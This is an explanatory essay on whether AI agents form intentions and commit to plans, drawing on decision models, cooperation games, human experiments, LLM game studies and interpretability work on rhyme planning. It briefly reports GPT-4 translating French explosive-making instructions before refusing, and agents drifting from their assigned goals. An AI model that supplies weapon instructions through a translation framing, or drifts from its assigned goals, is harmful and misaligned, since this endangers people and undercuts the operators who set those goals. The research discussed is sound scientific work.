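V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing takes c_R(d) of computation, and replanning takes c_P. The plan distance per action is δ_R(d) for repair and δ_P for replanning, and multiplying by n gives the total distance. σ is the loss per unit of plan distance to everyone who relies on the plan. W is the value of doing something else, such as handing the task to a person.

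Setting the payoffs from repair and replanning equal, and solving for σ, gives the price at which the agent should start to prefer a repaired plan even though replanning would otherwise be better:

σ*(d) = [ Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P ] / ( n [ δ_P − δ_R(d) ] )

The top of the fraction is what the agent gives up by repairing, and the bottom is the plan distance it avoids.

Tewari's baseline values are n = 30, V = 40, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. Suppose half the plan is damaged, so d = 0.5. The repaired plan is 2.83 units worse than the best one and takes 2.61 units of computation, leaving a net value of 34.56. A fresh plan leaves 37, so replanning is better by 2.44 if the agent ignores the effect on others. But replanning changes the plan by 24 units of distance and repair by only 3.75, a difference of 20.25. Dividing 2.44 by 20.25 gives a threshold penalty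 of about 0.12 per unit of distance. Replanning is still better at a penalty of 0.05, by 35.8 to 34.4, but repair is better at 0.2, by 33.8 to 32.2.

The same formula gives the lowest price at which repair is at least as good as replanning for other amounts of damage, and for an agent that can replan for free:

| Share of the plan affected | Replanning takes 3 units | Replanning is free |
|---|---|---|
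| 25% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Tewari chose the baseline values for illustration, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern follows from the formula. The less effort replanning takes, the more other people must stand to lose before the agent should keep a worse plan. If replanning takes no effort and nobody else relies on the plan, replanning yields V and repair yields V − Δ(d) − c_R(d), which is less whenever there is any damage, so the agent should replan every time. In this model, only other people's reliance can justify keeping a worse plan when replanning takes no effort. Tewari expects that as language models make planning easier, agents will replan after nearly every disturbance unless their designers make them consider how the changes affect others.

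Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and may have a financial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the algebra. The result depends on its assumptions, one of which is that a new plan is the best plan available. Real planners are imperfect, and a short-sighted planner's new plan may be worse than its old one. That may be why the bold Tileworld agent did best in worlds that changed slowly, even when planning took no time. So an agent may have a reason to keep its plan that has nothing to do with other people.

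Another assumption is that every unit of plan distance does the same harm. The colleague at the airport loses three hours if the flight changes, but nothing if the traveller has lunch somewhere else. A designer could set a separate penalty for changing each action, but would then have to find out who is relying on which actions.

The model also assumes that the harm grows steadily with the number of changes, but sometimes any change, however small, sends the whole plan back to a person for approval. Tewari points out that the loss from this step is the same whether the agent repairs the plan or replans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It gives the agent a reason to leave a working plan alone, but not a reason to prefer a small change to a large one once the agent has to change something.

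A high penalty for changes can also make an agent give up. If the damage affects the whole plan and the penalty is 0.67, repair and replanning both leave about 21 units. An agent that could get 30 by handing the task to a person should do that instead. With no penalty, it would have replanned and got 37. The penalty makes the route more predictable but, in this case, also makes the agent more likely to drop the plan.

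Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. If every revision carries some minimum penalty, the agent should keep a slightly outdated plan. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with, and proves that if this difficulty grows large enough, the agent should eventually stop repairing the plan and rebuild it. People who rely on such an agent should expect a run of small changes followed by a large one.

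The agent in this model has to store its existing plan so that it can measure how far a new plan departs from it. But it does not have to resist reconsideration. It could compare repairing, replanning and abandoning at every step, and the penalty for departing from the old plan would alone keep it from changing too much.

### Persistence in a stag hunt

An agent has a reason to resist reconsidering its plans when the harm from changing them depends on how much other people have relied on them. People rely on a plan only if they expect the agent to keep it. Suppose a partner gains 5 units by preparing for a joint task if the agent turns up, and loses 10 if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile only if the agent is more than two-thirds likely to turn up. If the agent is known to change its mind half the time, the partner will not prepare. Then nobody loses anything when the agent changes its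 mind again, so the agent has no reason to stop. An agent that weighs other people's losses case by case can get stuck this way, whereas a reputation for keeping plans gives the partner a reason to prepare.

Game theorists study problems of this kind with the stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone or join others to catch a much more valuable stag. Hunting the stag is the best choice only if enough others hunt it too. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a stag hunt on a 20 × 20 grid with three stags and 20 hares. Each agent could catch one animal per round. A hare was worth 1 point, and a stag was usually worth 5 points for each hunter required to catch it, if enough of them reached it.

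Some agents re-evaluated their target at every step. They watched how the others moved, estimated what each was after, simulated what might happen next, and chose the target with the highest average reward. Other agents headed for a stag and did not re-evaluate. Thinking took no time from the round, so any benefit from persistence did not come from saving time.

Whether persistent agents raised the group's score depended on how many hunters a stag required:

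| Hunters required | Effect of adding persistent stag hunters |
|---|---|
| 2 | lowers the score |
| 3 or 4 | a few raise the score, too many lower it |
| 5 or 6 | the more there are, the higher the score |
| 7 or more | a few make no difference, but a large enough number raises the score |

When a stag required only two hunters, agents that re-evaluated could coordinate without help, and persistence only made the group less flexible. When it required five or six, the re-evaluating agents tended to settle for hares unless others were already committed to the stag. When it required three, the group needed a much larger share of persistent agents in rounds of 10 steps than in rounds of 50. Huang and colleagues explain that agents need time to see where the others are going before joining them.

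In another experiment, every agent persisted for the same part of a 10-step round, then re-evaluated. When a stag required three to seven hunters, persisting for about half the round worked best. When it required two, persisting for more than 40 per cent of the round was worse than re-evaluating throughout. When it required eight or more, the persistent agents chased stags that they were unlikely to catch. Persistence could also be a sacrifice, since in groups with the best mix of agents, the most persistent ones usually scored less than the least persistent.

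In all these runs, Huang and colleagues chose the target for the persistent agents, so the results combine the benefit of sticking to a target with the benefit of having a good one. The benefit of a good target may be large, since agents that persisted in hunting hares never did better than agents that re-evaluated. A fairer test let the agents choose their own targets, with four hunters required to catch a stag. When a stag was worth 50 points per required hunter, agents that planned once and never reconsidered scored 0.782 on a normalized scale, against 0.716 for agents that re-evaluated at every step. When it was worth 10 points per required hunter, agents that planned once scored 0.510, against 0.607. Agents that re-evaluated part of the time did not clearly beat those that re-evaluated at every step at either reward.

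Huang and colleagues think that commitment helps mainly by making agents predictable to their partners, but this is a doubtful explanation of the 0.782. The comparison of group scores suggests that every agent in the group planned once and then stopped looking. If so, no agent could have used the others' predictability, because none was watching them. A simpler explanation, which Huang and colleagues also mention, is that agents that keep re-evaluating give up on hunts that would have succeeded.

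The groups that mixed both kinds of agent are better evidence that predictability helps, because some of their members were watching the other agents. Even there, the design favours persistence, because the watching agents assume that every other agent is heading for a fixed target. This is true of the persistent agents but often false of the others. If the watching agents had allowed for changes of target, they might have predicted each other better and needed fewer persistent partners.

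### Whether stable plans make an agent predictable

A delivery robot that never reconsiders its plan is easy to predict. If an office has moved, everyone who knows the plan can tell that the robot will take the parcel to the old address. They may be able to stop it in time, which is an advantage over a robot whose mistakes are unpredictable, but stopping it does not get the parcel delivered. Predictability can also make an agent easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues analyse the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. If some agents are committed to cooperating, the rest take advantage of them.

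An agent can also be predictable without stable plans. A navigation app that always recommends the fastest route may change its recommendation at every junction, but anyone with the same map and traffic data can work out what it will recommend. In general, someone who knows a continuous optimizer's goal, information and method of calculation can predict its choices as accurately as those of an agent that sticks to a plan.

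But observers seldom know all this. Suppose a booking agent always holds the cheaper of two flights, and each day there is a 30 per cent chance that the other flight becomes the cheaper one. Someone who sees the prices can always name the flight the agent is holding, but someone who knows only which flight it holds today has a 50.5 per cent chance of naming the one it will hold in five days, hardly better than tossing a coin. Now suppose the agent keeps its flight unless the other becomes at least £100 cheaper, and the chance of that is 1 per cent a day. The same person will be right about 95 per cent of the time without seeing any prices. Both agents have the same goal, which is equally easy to predict, but the stable plan makes it easier for people with little information to predict which flight the agent will hold.

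These people also benefit from knowing what would make the agent change its plan. If it has announced that it will switch flights whenever doing so saves £100, the colleague can check the prices before she leaves for the airport. If it switches just as rarely but for reasons that nobody else can see, she can do nothabout the 5 per cent of cases in which it switches.

Timely warnings can sometimes replace a stable plan. If the colleague hears about the new flight at breakfast, she can leave home three hours later and lose very little, but a warning that reaches her at the airport is too late. Frequent changes of plan may do little harm to another program that can redo its own bookings in a second, as long as it is told about them. The coordination argument is strongest when others have to commit early and cannot easily adjust.

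A stable plan is no use to an observer who can't find out what it is. If an agent kept to a plan stored in a form only it could interpret, it could rely on the plan in its own later steps, but the colleague would have to guess the plan from what the agent does. In the simulated stag hunt, agents could infer each other's targets because an agent crossing a grid shows its direction with almost every step. A booking agent may reveal nothing about its plan until it pays for a flight.

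## Detecting intentions from behaviour

Inferring a plan from behaviour is hard because an agent that keeps heading for the same target may have settled on it, or may find at every step that it is still the best one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change the situation so that an agent keeping its plan would act differently from one choosing afresh.

### Three signs of commitment in people

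Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for intentions in the behaviour of people playing navigation games. Players moved a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants, trying to use as few steps as possible. The instructions did not mention intentions, and sticking to one restaurant could make a player slower.

In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds each. They knew that at every step there was a 10 per cent chance that the character would drift to a nearby square. But in the last round, as soon as a player stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed the character the opposite way. If the character was 7 steps from each restaurant and the player moved towards restaurant A, the character would end up 8 steps from A and 6 from B. Even so, 35 of the 50 players went on to the restaurant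 they had first headed for. A simulated planner that maximized its expected reward switched to the other one in all 50 runs.

The second sign appeared at crossroads where two paths were equally short. One led to a single restaurant, and the other kept both within easy reach. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 students in the laboratory and then 61 people online. For 30 of the online players, they moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options open. The table gives the share of choices for the path that led to one restaurant, or for the same path after the restaurants had moved:

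| Steps before the crossroads | Laboratory | Online | Online, both paths open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested | not tested |

Players who had taken a few steps tended to give up their freedom to change restaurants. The last column shows that the shape of the barriers does not fully explain this, since online players who faced the crossroads immediately preferred to keep both options open, perhaps because they had not yet decided.

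The third experiment tested whether people commit to a distant target before they reach the near one. Twenty students played a game like Pac-Man in which two dots were always on the screen, with a new one appearing whenever a player ate one. If players had already planned to eat the remaining dot next, they should have favoured it over the new one. When the two were equally far away, they chose the older dot roughly 57 per cent of the time. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, they chose the further one in 17 per cent of trials if it was the older dot, but in only 4 per cent if it was new. They also set off towards older dots about 50 milliseconds sooner.

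This is the weakest of the three results because the older dot had been on the screen for longer, so players may have had more time to work out how to reach it.

### Why an optimal planner shows none of them

The simulated planner used a Markov decision process whose state did not include where the character had been heading. Suppose reaching a restaurant earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. After the push, going to B is worth 14 points and going to A is worth 12, so the planner goes to B. At the crossroads, both paths are equally short, so both choices are worth the same. If anything, random drifts are a reason to keep both restaurants within reach, since a drift may bring either one closer. Two equally distant dots also have equal value, whichever appeared first. Cheng and colleagues added some randomness to the planner's choices, which made it err more often but did not bias it towards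 its earlier target.

A planner whose state includes its current plan could still favour its earlier target. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that any agent that first chooses a goal and then pursues it can be described this way. Fixing the goal makes it easier to find a good way of reaching it, but the agent may persist with a bad goal. The navigation results therefore suggest that some trace of an earlier choice influenced later ones, but they cannot show whether that trace was a separate kind of mental state.

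An agent can also have an intention without showing all three signs. Cheng and colleagues consider an agent that picks a restaurant at random and sticks to it. After the push it would carry on to the same restaurant, but at the crossroads it would have no preference between the paths, since both lead to that restaurant equally quickly. Something else must explain why people avoid the open path. They may find it easier to think about one target, or be in the habit of making their aims clear to others. Neither might be true of an artificial agent with a stable plan.

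### Persisting with a half-full net

Players in the first navigation game lost no progress when they changed restaurants, but people who give up on real projects usually do. Eleanor Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a fishing game. In each round, players were offered crab, octopus and fish, and added one to a net. The net could hold only one kind of seafood, so a player who switched lost everything in it. Players scored only when they filled a net. The offers changed gradually, with occasional large jumps.

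Suppose a net holds 33 units and already contains 20 units of crab. If each round continues to offer 2 units of crab or 11 of fish, the player needs seven more rounds to fill the net with crab, but only three to empty it and fill it with fish. The player should switch, even though this throws away 20 units of crab. If each round offers only 4 units of fish, starting again takes nine rounds, so the player should carry on with crab.

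Continuing is often the right choice, so counting how often people persist would not reveal a bias. Holton and colleagues instead compared the players' choices with those of a model that simulated many possible sequences of future offers and chose whatever would fill the net fastest on average. The 30 players persisted for longer than the model, and the bias grew as the net filled. In a separate study of 23 people with brain damage, those with damage to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, persisted less. Their choices were no more random than the other patients', and they filled their nets faster, so people's extra commitment was a disadvantage, at least in this game.

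In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a text version of the game. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments to imitate people. Each model played 40 games of 300 rounds. The main measure was the indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be, according to the simulation model, before a player is as likely to switch as to continue. It is zero for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that gives up too soon.

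| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when giving up a worse goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than people | too few switches to calculate |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Gemini and Qwen came close to the human bias, and the differences were not statistically significant. But Qwen filled fewer nets, probably because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. GPT-5 chose about as well as people after giving up a goal, but persisted longer. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each.

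The numbers may not apply to newer models. The game also makes it hard to tell whether a model has a plan. Each prompt listed the contents of the net and the model's earlier choices, so a model could persist by reading what was in the net and adding more of the same. The push in the navigation game is a cleaner test because it removes the player's progress and leaves only the earlier choice of target.

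### What an agent is trying to bring about

The experiments so far test whether an agent sticks to a target, but not what it is trying to achieve by acting as it does. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a causal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would become just as good for the agent when guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

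In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 units to him, losing the garage is worth −4 to him, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage leaves him with 6 units and doing nothing leaves him with 0. If he were certain to get the money anyway, doing nothing would leave him with 10, so he would have no reason to start the fire. He therefore intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still leave him with 0, so he would still start the fire. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car.

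In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy, and U the agent's utility. Let Y be a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and W the circumstances in which their values are guaranteed. The central condition is that, for some available π̂,

E_π[ ΣU ] ≤ E_π̂[ ΣU with Y fixed, in W, at the values it has under π ].

Here E is the expected value. In Bob's case, the condition is 6 ≤ 10 when Y is the insurance money, which is true, and 6 ≤ 0 when Y is the car, which is false. The condition would also be true if Y contained both the money and the car, so Ward and colleagues exclude the car by requiring that no smaller Y or W satisfy it. The definition still allows several reasons that are each too weak alone, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction.

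An observer who does not know an agent's utility can test whether it intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end, so getting the coin was not its purpose. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin.

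The test is less reliable with language models, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may affect its behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it more cautious, but under the test the refusal would count as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive.

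This definition captures the purpose of an act but leaves out persistence. By this definition, Bob intends to get the insurance money whether he planned the fire for a month, turning down offers for the garage because they conflicted with his plan, or thought of it a minute ago. If he plans to start the fire next Tuesday and has done nothing yet, there is no act to test. Ward and colleagues say that their notion differs from an intention for the future. In an appendix, they say that it covers commitment because it applies to a whole policy, which also fixes the agent's later decisions. But the optimal planner in the navigation game also has a policy, and under that policy it changes restaurants after the push.

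*Towards Responsible AI* defines a measure that does follow an agent over time. At each state, it compares the agent's chance of reaching a goal with the best and worst chances that any comparable policy would give it:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If a delivery robot has a 70 per cent chance of delivering a parcel, and the best policy would give it 90 per cent and the worst 10 per cent, then ρ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The agent counts as committed if, from some point on, ρ stays above a chosen threshold for as long as the goal is neither hopeless nor practically certain. This is a reasonable measure of how steadily an agent pursues a goal, but it cannot show that anything keeps the agent from reconsidering, because an agent that works out its best action afresh at every step can get a perfect score. In its basic form, the measure even assumes that the agent's policy has no memory.

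### Switching costs

An agent may persist to avoid a loss or extra effort. In the fishing game, players who change course lose the contents of the net, but the simulation model already accounts for this. Mental effort is harder to rule out. In the navigation games, players who changed restaurants had to plan a new route, and Cheng and colleagues think this could explain why they carried on after the push. But the first experiment had no barriers, so a new route was easy to find. Cheng and colleagues also mention a follow-up study in which people persisted more when someone was watching, although the route was no harder to plan.

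Holton and colleagues found a pattern that a fixed switching threshold does not explain. As the net filled, people became less sensitive both to better alternatives and to falling offers for the seafood they were collecting, but their sensitivity to alternatives fell more. Suppose a booking agent changes hotels only when this saves more than £30. It should switch whether its current hotel becomes £40 more expensive or another becomes £40 cheaper. An agent whose plan filters out other hotels might react to the price rise but miss the price cut.

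An experimenter could test more directly whether an agent keeps its plan because switching takes effort, by giving it a complete new plan and offering to make all the changes for it. If the agent then switches whenever the new plan is even slightly better, the effort of changing probably held it back before. If it still keeps the old plan, its persistence needs another explanation.

### Inertia

An agent may also persist because it tends to repeat whatever it did last. *Technical Report* (2025) studied how language-model agents drift from their assigned goals. Some agents spent a while on an instrumental goal before they were due to return to the original one. The longer this phase lasted, the further their final stated goals departed from the original, and their actions drifted too. This is the wrong kind of persistence for a plan, because someone following a plan normally moves on once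 an instrumental goal has served its purpose, as when a person withdraws cash for dinner and then goes to eat.

Molinaro and colleagues found an even simpler kind of repetition when GPT-5.4 played a different browser game, in which it had to choose a potion and guess the recipe. On average it chose the same potion as in the previous round 84 per cent of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 27 per cent of rounds. It also tended to repeat its guesses whether or not they had worked.

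An experimenter can distinguish a plan from inertia by making the plan require a change of action. If a robot is heading down a corridor to an office and someone blocks the way, it would keep pushing forward if it were moving by inertia, but should look for another route if it had a plan to reach the office. The experimenter can then apply the test from Ward and colleagues by having someone else deliver the robot's parcel. If the robot was going to the office only to deliver the parcel, it should now stop.

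Research on children suggests that human persistence is more than inertia. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues tested whether 50 children aged five and six stuck to partial plans. They found that the six-year-olds showed commitment similar to adults' but the five-year-olds did not, and that commitment was associated with better executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention and actions. If the effect were only inertia, we would expect five-year-olds to show it too.

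### Imitation of human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which includes many descriptions of people persisting and of experiments on persistence. The data from the original fishing study were public, and Molinaro and colleagues cannot rule out that Gemini trained on them. This might explain why Gemini resembled people on all three measures. But imitation does not automatically produce the right bias. Centaur had far more direct training on human choices, and it switched too early. (It also often gave invalid answers, so its results may say little about commitment.)

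A useful control would change the task so that copying people no longer produces the right pattern. The experimenter could replace the seafood with invented words, alter the rules, and make the offers so volatile that a sensible player would rarely persist. Molinaro and colleagues used invented words in their potion game, and most of the models' habits stayed the same, but they report no such version of the fishing game.

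Even if a model learned to persist from human text, it could still have plan states, since people also learn many of their planning habits from others. Imitation is a rival explanation to plan states only if the model reproduces the outward pattern of persistence in familiar settings and has nothing to guide it in new ones.

### Failure to notice a change

Finally, an agent may carry on because it has not noticed a change. Claude's behaviour in the fishing game could reflect extreme commitment, or Claude may not have been comparing the offers at all. A change that the agent never detects cannot show how strongly the agent resists reconsidering.

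It is difficult to tell whether an agent persists because of a plan or because of narrow attention, since one role of a plan is to keep the agent from considering certain options. Between rounds of the fishing game, Holton and colleagues briefly showed people the three seafood symbols and asked where each had been. People remembered the position of the one they were collecting more accurately, and those with the largest difference in accuracy tended to persist the most. Their plans may have directed their attention, or their narrow attention may have kept them from changing plans.

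If the agent is software, an experimenter can copy it, give the copy the current situation without the agent's history, and let it choose a target. If the copy chooses the better option, the history is making a difference; if it also misses that option, the original agent's persistence may be due to poor perception or judgement. The experimenter can ask a second copy, with the full history, what the current options are, since asking the original might prompt it to reconsider. The experimenter should also improve the alternative gradually, because an agent with an ordinary intention should switch to it at some point, whereas an agent that does not see the alternative will carry on however good it becomes.

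When the agent receives new information also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action an agent favoured at successive points in its reasoning before a move. On average, the preference changed six times before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. But the study identifies this point by looking back for the last change, and an agent that was still open to persuasion would have such a point too. To test for resistance, one could give the same new information to one copy of the agent before its preference settles and to another copy afterwards. If the preference is equally strong in both but the second copy is less likely to change it, settling has made the preference more resistant.

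A more intrusive control removes the suspected plan state. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its commitments in a store outside the language model. On one puzzle game, the agent's score for abandoning its goals was 0 with the store and 1, the maximum, without it. A separate measure of errors stayed at zero, so removing the store did not make the agent worse at everything. However, the researchers could calculate the abandonment score in only two of the three runs without the store.

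## Looking for intentions inside neural networks

Researchers can easily remove an agent's commitments when its designers keep them in a separate store, because they know where the store is. A neural network has no such labelled store. If training has produced a plan state in the network, researchers have to find it before they can test what it does.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations carry information about the text so far, and sometimes about words the model has yet to write.

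### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

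Probes can also use a model's activations on a prompt to predict features of its whole response, such as length. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* and treat it as evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) think this evidence is too weak. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict without needing to plan. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

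To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and check whether its behavior changes. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. In patching, they replace some activations with ones recorded while the same model processed a different text.

Hanna and Ameisen require two effects before they call something planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word ("forward planning"), and it must cause the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word ("backward planning"). Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning.

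Forward planning resembles the way an intention controls conduct, and backward planning resembles the way an agent chooses means to an end. But a representation could have both effects without filtering out other options or resisting reconsideration.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of such planning comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended "had to grab it", and it added a line that ended "like a starving rabbit". The model's activations already represented "rabbit" before it began writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "habit" much more often, with different words leading up to it. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model could end the line with "green", although it did not rhyme.

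In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders cannot inspect. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 85 first lines to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. To steer a model from one rhyme family to another, they took the difference between the two families' average activations, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token at the end of the first line.

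In one example, Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a first line ending with "a bird's wing", and it continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The lines differ from the third word on, so steering changed more than the rhyme. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced a correct rhyme without steering.

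Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. The success rate was similar for lines written under steering.

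They found the same pattern with questions. Steering could change an answer from "an elephant" to "a whale", for example, and it shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before the model produced the noun. This happened in all 23 models.

### A stored choice or a second look

These results leave open whether the model has stored a choice. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one, so it could go back to the first line each time it needs the rhyme. Steering at the last word of that line might change the rhyme only by altering information that the model later uses to choose it.

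Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 open models by comparing two places, the rhyme word itself and the line break after it. In the larger models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui then patched each place with activations from a line that had a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

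| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the information at the line break. In the other models the information was there but had almost no effect, which confirms Hanna and Ameisen's worry about probes. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Patching only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, while patching everything at the line break in the best single layer produced it 63 per cent of the time. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is very large.

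Even Gemma-3 27B does not depend entirely on its stored copy. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its access to either the rhyme word or the line break, and failed only when they blocked both.

A model can also store a rhyme without deciding which word to use. The first line requires a rhyme with "fright", and "night", "light" and "sight" would all do. A model that has copied the sound to the line break has kept track of this requirement but hasn't chosen a word. The representation of "rabbit" in Claude comes closer to a choice because it is specific to one word.

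### How far ahead the preparation goes

Hanna and Ameisen found clear backward planning over a very short distance. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Setting its internal features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely, and in cases where it had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely.

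Their results on couplets were mostly negative. They steered the models towards a new rhyme and compared the second lines the models wrote with and without steering. If steering had made a model prepare for the new rhyme, the steered line should have been easier to finish with it. But when they removed the last word of each line and steered the model again, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. In most cases the model seemed to write the line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme near the end.

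This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in every model, including the Qwen-3 family, but they used a different test. They measured whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and a few words just before the end can be enough for that, as when "in the" makes "night" more likely. They also found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B had most of their effect towards the end of the line. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night". Both sets of results are consistent with a model that prepares for the last few words but seldom for the whole line.

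Even a plan for the whole line would not last long, because the rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. Nothing new arrives during those tokens, so the plan has no opportunity to resist reconsideration. By contrast, an agent that books a trip may write thousands of tokens between choosing a hotel and paying for it, and has to deal with new prices and messages along the way.

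Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models they studied plan so little because, during most of their training, they never have to continue from their own mistakes. A language model in this stage predicts the next word of a text that someone else wrote, so if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still continues with "an". In reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself, it does have to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Findings from couplets may therefore underestimate how much agents plan after a lot of such training on long tasks.

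### Williams's five properties

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares such representations with intentions in a paper called "Intention-like representations in language models?" He explains the argument in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. Drawing largely on Bratman, he lists five properties that intentions typically have:

- Directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should change to fit the fridge. An intention to put beer there should change the fridge.
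- Distality. An intention can concern the distant future, such as retirement.
- Abstraction. An intention can leave details open, as a partial plan does.
- Commitment. An intention settles a question, fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration.
- Planning. An intention raises problems about means and filters out conflicting options.

Williams applies the list to two kinds of representation. One is the output feature, which makes a model more likely to write a particular word, such as "rabbit". The other is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues identified in models that pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model continues with "down". Todd and colleagues extracted activations that seem to represent the task of finding opposites. When they inserted these into a model that was processing only the word "common", it wrote "rare".

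Both kinds do fairly well on distality and abstraction. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Williams has evidence of effects at least ten tokens ahead, and he thinks longer distances are possible. A function vector is abstract in that it specifies a task and leaves the answer open, but it may depend on the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept point in almost unrelated directions when the questions are open-ended and when they are multiple-choice. Someone who intends to buy a ticket to Rome, by contrast, does not need a different intention for each kind of ticket machine. Opiełka and colleagues also found representations, which they call concept vectors, that vary less with the format.

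It is harder to say whether both kinds of representation have a directive function. They cause the model to write certain things, as a directive state should. But they can also be active while the model is processing the prompt and writing nothing, and then they may only describe the text. Some philosophers add that a state has a function only if it exists because of its past effects, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Much of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text, so the representations' ability to direct what it writes could be a side effect. Williams thinks the answer may depend on how a particular model was trained.

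The evidence on planning comes mainly from the output features. The feature for "rabbit" affects the words that come before "rabbit", and a more general feature for rhyming with "grab it" activates the "rabbit" feature, much as having a goal leads someone to think of ways to achieve it. The research on function vectors did not examine how the vectors affect one another.

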